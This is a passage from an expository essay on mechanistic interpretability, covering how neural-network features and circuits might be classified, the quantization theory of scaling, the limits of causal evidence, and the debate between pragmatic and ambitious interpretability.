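$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})=\tfrac12,$$

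which correctly suggests that they have something in common, even though the dictionary has no entry for pets. In the dictionary with three latents, $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are all perpendicular, so their angles contain no trace of the hierarchy. It is visible only in when the latents are active, because the dog latent is never active without the pet latent. The network is the same in both cases, so a tree based on angles may describe the dictionary more than the network.

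A tree also has no obvious place for a feature that combines several others. The Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues decomposed could belong under scientists, famous people or any of its other components. Animal species rarely pose this problem because their lineages seldom merge, but a network can combine features freely. If the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues is right, chemistry is a better model than a family tree, and the latent would be classified by the atoms it contains.

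Some features may not have separate members to classify. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) considers the possibility that a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Days of the week would then form a continuous curve with infinitely many directions, none more basic than the rest, and "Tuesday" would be one position on that curve. If such a feature is linear in the sense that Anthropic proposes, the distance from zero gives its strength and the angle gives its meaning.

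### Prevalence and very rare features

The atomic theory suggests ranking features by how often they occur in the data, which gives each atom its own place unless two are equally common. Tests by Peng and colleagues partly support the theory's prediction that wider dictionaries add progressively rarer atoms.

Ranking features by frequency doesn't group related ones together. A feature for base64 text might rank next to one for weddings because they are equally common. The ranks would also change with the data, since base64 is much more common in code than in novels.

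It might be impossible to fill in most of such a ranking. Anthropic trained an SAE that found 13 million features in one of its Claude models, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Anthropic suggests that there are at least a hundred times more features, or over a billion. It compares the features that are too rare to find to dark matter. The estimate assumes that knowing about a coffee shop requires a feature for it. A model might instead combine features for coffee, the city and the words in the shop's name, in which case there could be far fewer features.

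### Skills ranked by how much they help

Ranking skills by usefulness might explain both which skills a network has and when it learned them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose such a ranking to explain *scaling laws*, the smooth curves along which average loss falls as models grow. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, called *quanta*, such as a fact or the ability to continue a number sequence. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first.

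Suppose the $k$-th quantum helps on a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of inputs, and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the inputs that need it. After $n$ quanta, the loss that the model could still remove is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss also falls as a power of model size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. With that exponent, halving the removable loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

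The first experiment used an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. Each subtask is to determine whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

To look for quanta in language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently. They grouped tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. Many of the clusters were coherent, including one whose tokens continued a number sequence. When they plotted cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes, the slope was about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08.

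The estimated uncertainty is 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible, but the test is weak. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means $\alpha$ is between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the removable loss would take about 5 times as many quanta if $\alpha$ is 0.44, and over 30 million times as many if it is 0.04.

In the theory's simplest version, one quantum is responsible for predicting each token, so the loss on a token should drop at a single model size. For most tokens, however, it improves at several. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes, and concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta researchers find often don't correspond to interpretable skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss depends on the number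 of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

Evidence from larger training runs is more favourable. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and levelled off again, at similar times in runs with different seeds. The distribution of these drop times accounted for most of the shape of the overall loss curve. However, Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to each token, which captures the main drop but could miss smaller ones. Two tokens learned at the same time could also depend on entirely different components.

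Ranking components by how much they lower the loss also fails to place some of them clearly. A backup name mover head contributes almost nothing while the main name mover heads are working, but it has a clear function when they fail.

### Prerequisites and the order of learning

Frequency alone can't determine the order of learning if some skills depend on others. *On the creation of narrow AI* tests this with four simple tasks, each using a different set of four bits, and a fifth, combined task that uses all 16. All five were equally common in training, but networks learned the combined task after the four simpler ones. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task, but none of the 40 trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

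Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore replace the single ranking with a network of prerequisites. Among the quanta a model is ready to learn, the next should be the one with the highest

$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need it and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. For example, computing $x^8$ becomes much easier once a network can square numbers, because squaring three times gives the answer. A quantum that 10% of examples need, with a difficulty of 5, has a priority of 0.02. One that only 4% need, with a difficulty of 1, has a priority of 0.04 and should come first.

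This predicts more than a plain ranking does, but a computation's place can change with the data. In one experiment, networks could solve some "child" tasks by building on the answers to simpler "parent" tasks. When child tasks were 1.1 times as common as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When the tasks were the same but the children were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parents.

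Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate quanta from the training of a small transformer that writes numbers as English words. They used these to build a simpler model, which chose the same next token as the transformer 84.7% of the time. In a related analysis, later quanta tended to be needed less often, as the theory predicts. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually.

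Components that change function during training are harder to place in an order of learning. In Pythia 160M, for example, head L4H6 is only temporarily a name mover. A developmental classification could give such a head two entries or record its whole history, but a single date of formation would be misleading.

### Code constructs grouped by form

Some groups emerge only when researchers cluster components without deciding in advance what the components should have in common. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) studied how an eight-layer transformer trained on Python code represents 106 concepts. Of these, 43 are grammatical constructs, such as loops, and 63 are built-in objects, such as the `print` function. The model is sparse, so most of the values an MLP layer adds to the residual stream are zero.

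For each construct, Wilam kept only the neurons that were active regardless of which built-in object the code also contained. ("Neuron" here means one of the 2,048 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the stream.) For constructs with a distinctive keyword, he also removed neurons that responded to the keyword alone, such as to "break" in "break time". He then clustered the concepts by how many of their remaining neurons they shared.

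Six constructs formed a group in layer 3: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. Their meanings have little in common. For example, `import` loads a library, `break` leaves a loop and `pass` does nothing. But each is a complete statement that needs no indented block beneath it. Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by computational form rather than by meaning.

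This principle would be interesting because it predicts that constructs of the same form should also group together in other models and programming languages. The evidence so far is thin. In later layers, the group splits across at least two branches of the clustering tree, although its members remain closer to one another than to other constructs. The headline figure, that 62.5% of the most active neurons for these constructs respond to the concept and not just the keyword, is based on only 16 neurons, of which 10 did so. The paper also reports 1,276 combinations, but 43 constructs and 63 objects make 2,709 pairs.

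The prompts may explain part of the grouping. `break`, `continue` and `pass` take no arguments, so the built-in object has to appear elsewhere in the code, which may make their prompts similar. Wilam did not ablate any neurons, so it is also unclear whether the model uses them to process these constructs.

### A periodic table of features

*Zoom In* raised the possibility of a "periodic table of visual features" in 2020. Researchers could build one if universality were true in the strongest sense and they kept finding the same features in every model. Olah returned to this hope in 2023 and argued that each universal feature would help researchers start to understand models that do not exist yet.

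Early vision comes closest to having a periodic table. Its families have variables, gaps and circuits that follow from one another, and curve detectors appear in several architectures. But the periodic table also depends on a single whole number, the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, which has no known counterpart in neural networks. That number determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, which largely determines its chemistry.

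A component's properties have several causes. The data determine which patterns are common, the architecture determines which parts can communicate, and the seed affects which neurons do what. Training rewards low loss regardless of how the parts are arranged. There is therefore little reason to expect one principle to organise all components. Boyd's account allows for this, because different causes can keep different clusters of properties together. Rotated shapes in photographs may produce families of curve detectors, while limited communication produces specialised branches. Each principle should then work only where its cause is present, which roughly matches the evidence.

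A map of dependencies between circuits is probably the best candidate for a unifying principle. Olah speculates that if researchers knew which circuits depend on which others, how much capacity each needs and how much each lowers the loss, they might explain both how training unfolds and scaling laws. The prerequisites that Minniti and colleagues describe are a small version of such a map. Since the order of learning they found changed with the data, a larger map would probably have to specify the training data as well as the circuits.

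One way to test whether the principles have a common basis is to see whether a component's place under one predicts its place under another. Curve detectors are a promising case because they belong to one family and the curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b are all in one branch. Under the theory of quanta, the whole family should also form at about the same time if curves at every orientation are about equally common and equally hard to detect. Testing this prediction would require checkpoints from the training of InceptionV1 or a similar network.

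## Describing a network and explaining it

A classification can include every component of a network without giving a *mechanistic explanation* of how the network does anything. Similarly, an anatomist could list the heart's chambers and valves without knowing how the heart moves blood.

### What a mechanistic explanation contains

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. In the induction circuit, the entities are a previous-token head, an induction head and the residual stream between them, and the activities are attending, recording and copying. The organisation matters because if the two heads swapped layers, the induction head would run before the previous-token head had made the record it needs.

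Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and triggering the behaviour should change what the part does. Ablation tests only the first of these. Craver also warns that words such as "encode" and "process" often stand in for a step that nobody can yet describe. The word "represents" in "this latent represents weddings" may be another example.

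*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this tradition to neural networks. It requires an explanation to be about the network itself and not a larger system built around it, to refer to things that exist in the network, to follow the causes from input to output without gaps, and to be falsifiable.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. For example, a network that adds hours on a clock might place the hours on a circle. "It looks up the answer in a table" and "it adds angles" would be equally faithful to its behaviour, but only the second could also match its activations.

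### How it works and why it formed

Biologists have long separated the question of how a trait works from the question of why it evolved. Ernst Mayr explained in 1961 that a warbler flies south partly because shorter days change its physiology, and partly because natural selection favoured warblers that left before the insects ran out.

Researchers can ask the same two questions about a structure in a neural network: how it works and why it formed. The steps of the induction circuit explain how induction heads work. The heads presumably form because text often repeats itself, copying lowers the loss, and gradient descent can reach the circuit in small steps. Researchers can study how the trained network works by ablating a head. To find out why the head formed, they have to change the data, the architecture or the training method and train again, as Olsson and colleagues did when they gave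 attention heads easier access to the previous token.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. They expect *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of training, to explain this, and suggest it would be to interpretability roughly what physics is to biology. They also compare its role to that of evolution, which explains anatomical facts that would otherwise look arbitrary.

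Such a theory may not explain individual components. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe coarse statistics of training and concede that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, so it is hard to see how anyone could derive a dog detector from first principles. A more realistic aim is to derive the assumptions cataloguers already make. For example, the theory might show when features correspond to directions, or when only a few are active at once.

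### Does description have to come first?

Much of the work in this field rests on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. A mechanistic explanation cites parts, what they do and how they are organised.
2. Nobody can cite a part without first identifying it.
3. Identifying parts and what they do is cataloguing.
4. So cataloguing has to come before explaining.

Explanations cite parts by definition here, and it is hard to deny that those parts need identifying. The weak step is equating identification with cataloguing, since explaining one behaviour requires identifying only the parts involved in it. Wang and colleagues had no catalogue of GPT-2 small's 144 heads when they explained how it completes the sentence about Mary and John. They identified the name movers while working out the explanation.

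A deeper objection is that nobody can choose the parts without some explanation in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which seem to find features without human guidance. Anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once. A TopK SAE discards the weakest activations, so anyone who uses one also assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. If these assumptions are wrong, the catalogue will contain the wrong parts, however carefully researchers label them.

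Some methods reverse the order and start with an explanation, a hypothesis that determines which parts of the network the researcher looks for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. In the second, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables.

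The objection does not make description pointless. Assuming that features are sparse directions falls far short of explaining how a network adds numbers, and an SAE can turn up latents that its users did not expect. But the objection refutes the strict ordering. Researchers guess at the parts, try to explain something with them, and revise the list when the explanation fails. Stander and colleagues did this when they replaced matrix entries with cosets in networks that compose permutations. A catalogue that nobody has tried to use in an explanation has not been tested in this way.

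### A microprocessor as a test case

The 2014 neuroscience essay *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* warns about description without explanation. It imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card, so she learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how a computer works.

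In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this experiment. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Its 3,510 transistors and all their connections are known, and the simulation records the state of every transistor. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They then applied standard methods for studying brains and compared the results with the chip's known design.

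| Method | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | some transistors are necessary for only one game | they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition |
| Compare activity with what is on screen | some transistors closely track the brightness of the latest pixel | the five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
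| Average the activity in each region | regions have different rhythms | the rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | true, but in Pitfall the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | some patterns track the clock and the switch between reading and writing | both signals are real but reveal little about the computation |

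Removing a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing any of the other 385 affected only one or two games, so a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Even with perfect data, Jonas and Kording could not recover the chip's organisation with any of the methods. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on other units, such as the one that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy.

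In much the same way, interpretability researchers sort neurons and heads by their weights, by what activates them and by what fails when they are removed. These are the first three methods in the table. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which was used to find the six patterns, resembles an SAE because both rewrite activity as a sum of parts whose strengths cannot be negative.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on something more complicated. They also admit that their experiments were crude. They simulated only the start of each game, and removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can isolate a single operation in a neural network, either by using repeated random tokens to study induction or by training a small network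 only on modular addition. The warning therefore applies less to the accounts of those circuits than to labels and ablations based on broad collections of text.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more optimistically that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That may be right, but the simulated chip had the same advantages, and the methods still failed on it.

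*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that researchers who test their methods on simple systems with a known design may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expected. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. They call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and think the field can succeed only if it is true. Success in explaining networks that do modular addition supports the conjecture only for networks about that simple.

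Another response to the study is to define understanding more precisely. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that a description should be short and should let its user predict the smallest changes that would make the system behave in a different, chosen way. For example, someone who understands the chip's adder could say which few connections to change to make it subtract, but the list of transistors that Donkey Kong needs doesn't provide that information.

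### What causal evidence supports

Researchers describe a network when they report that a component is active on certain inputs, and they explain it when they claim that the component helps produce the output. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to separate the evidence for weaker and stronger claims, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

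| Rung | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | whether the model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse? | whether the same holds for other prompts |

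Suppose an early layer detects violent topics, and this signal separately causes refusal and activates a direction in layer 10. The direction will predict refusal well, but removing it will not affect refusal. A single ablation might show that the direction doesn't cause refusal, which further observation on the same prompts would not.

Interventions also have limits. In *activation patching*, researchers replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. If the output changes, the component is enough to shift the behaviour, but other components might shift it equally well. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example. Joshi and colleagues therefore object to calling a set of components "the" circuit for a behaviour on this evidence alone.

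They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about a concept are hard to test, for instance whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. A researcher must know which activations represent "harmful" and which others should change along with them. Anyone can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, but that only answers a question about the activation.

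Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

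### Several explanations for one small network

Even evidence from interventions can fit several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks so small that they could list every candidate. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An invented network shows how the ambiguity arises. Neuron P counts how many inputs are 1, neuron Q counts how many are 0, and the output is the smaller of the two counts.

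| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To describe this with logic gates, a researcher has to reduce each neuron to two values. The researcher can read P as "at least one input is 1" and Q as "at least one input is 0", so that the output is 1 when both statements are true. P can also be read as "both inputs are 1" and Q as "both inputs are 0", so that the output is 1 when neither statement is true. Both descriptions are correct for every input.

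An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If a researcher sets P to 2 and leaves Q at 1, the output stays at 1, as the "at least one" description predicts. The "both" description predicts 0. A description that kept all three values of each neuron would not have been ambiguous.

The ambiguity was much worse in the trained network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers then worked in the other direction, testing two candidate algorithms by intervention. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

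As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

These networks are an extreme case because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so a candidate explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. A language model has to meet far more demands, which might rule out more candidates, but it also has far more parts. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that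 anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

Their test for circuits is also limited. A circuit that still works after everything else is removed can do the job alone, but the intact network may do it differently. Stricter criteria would also require explaining the excluded parts and every state of the included ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has a single ideal explanation, which real explanations approach to varying degrees. This claim is compatible with the enumeration, because a network can have one true mechanism even if the usual tests do not identify it. But the claim gives researchers little practical help, since they cannot check their explanations against the ideal one.

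Some people will accept having several explanations of a network, and choosing between them may not matter if they agree about every intervention that anyone wants to make. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that make the same predictions from different basic quantities. In the invented network, however, the two descriptions disagreed about a simple intervention, so a researcher who relied on the wrong one would have made a false prediction.

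### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend looking at components and describing them in words, which may seem pointless if causal evidence is demanding and often inconclusive. They argue that interpretability is too young for researchers to know which hypotheses to test. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations of the Sun's heat would not have included nuclear physics. Numbers help researchers decide between a few known hypotheses but are less useful for finding new ones.

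Summary statistics can also hide important differences. Olah and Jermyn cite Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spreads and correlation that look completely different when plotted. When their own team tried a different penalty for training SAEs, the summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers then inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

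Qualitative work needs its own standard, and Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study rather than from noise or the measuring method. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 1660s, he needed no error bars, because a flaw in the lens would not produce the appearance of cells. The weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a similar case. Such a pattern remains notable even if the researcher picked it out from hundreds of dull ones, but it does not show how common such patterns are.

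The pattern also has to come from what the network learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. Olah and Jermyn warn that these maps can look richly structured when much of the structure comes from the image itself. SAE latents pose the same problem, since Heap and colleagues obtained well-labelled latents from networks with random weights.

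The microprocessor's clock signal and rhythms were real patterns in the chip, but they did not explain how it computes. A signal of structure is therefore good evidence that there is something to describe, but explanation requires further work.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They report that their team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They measure progress on *proxy tasks*, stand-ins for the final goal that researchers can test now. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model, steering it or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

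This approach guards against some of the failures above, because it is easier to judge whether a method detects or changes a particular behaviour than whether a latent's label is right. It also does not require a complete explanation, which may be unattainable for a large model.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task counts only if it rules out other reasons for that success. Suppose a detector of harmful requests works on a test set in which every harmful request contains a word such as "bomb". It may have found the model's representation of harm, or only its representation of those words. Either would give the same score on that test set, but a detector of those words would miss harmful requests phrased without them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but raises a related worry that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the further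 it may drift from the goal.

Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding increasingly simple and faithful circuits. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a fair point about great discoveries, but it leaves out the projects that had no clear use in advance and never turned out to have one.

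The two aims overlap if practical success means using a description to predict which small change will produce a chosen behaviour, as the minimal-intervention definition requires. The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues built by hand passed a test much like this, because the weights came from their account of the circuit. Researchers can also steer a model with a direction found by comparing its activations on two sets of prompts. This may work just as well in practice, but they don't need to know which later components respond to the direction, or how.
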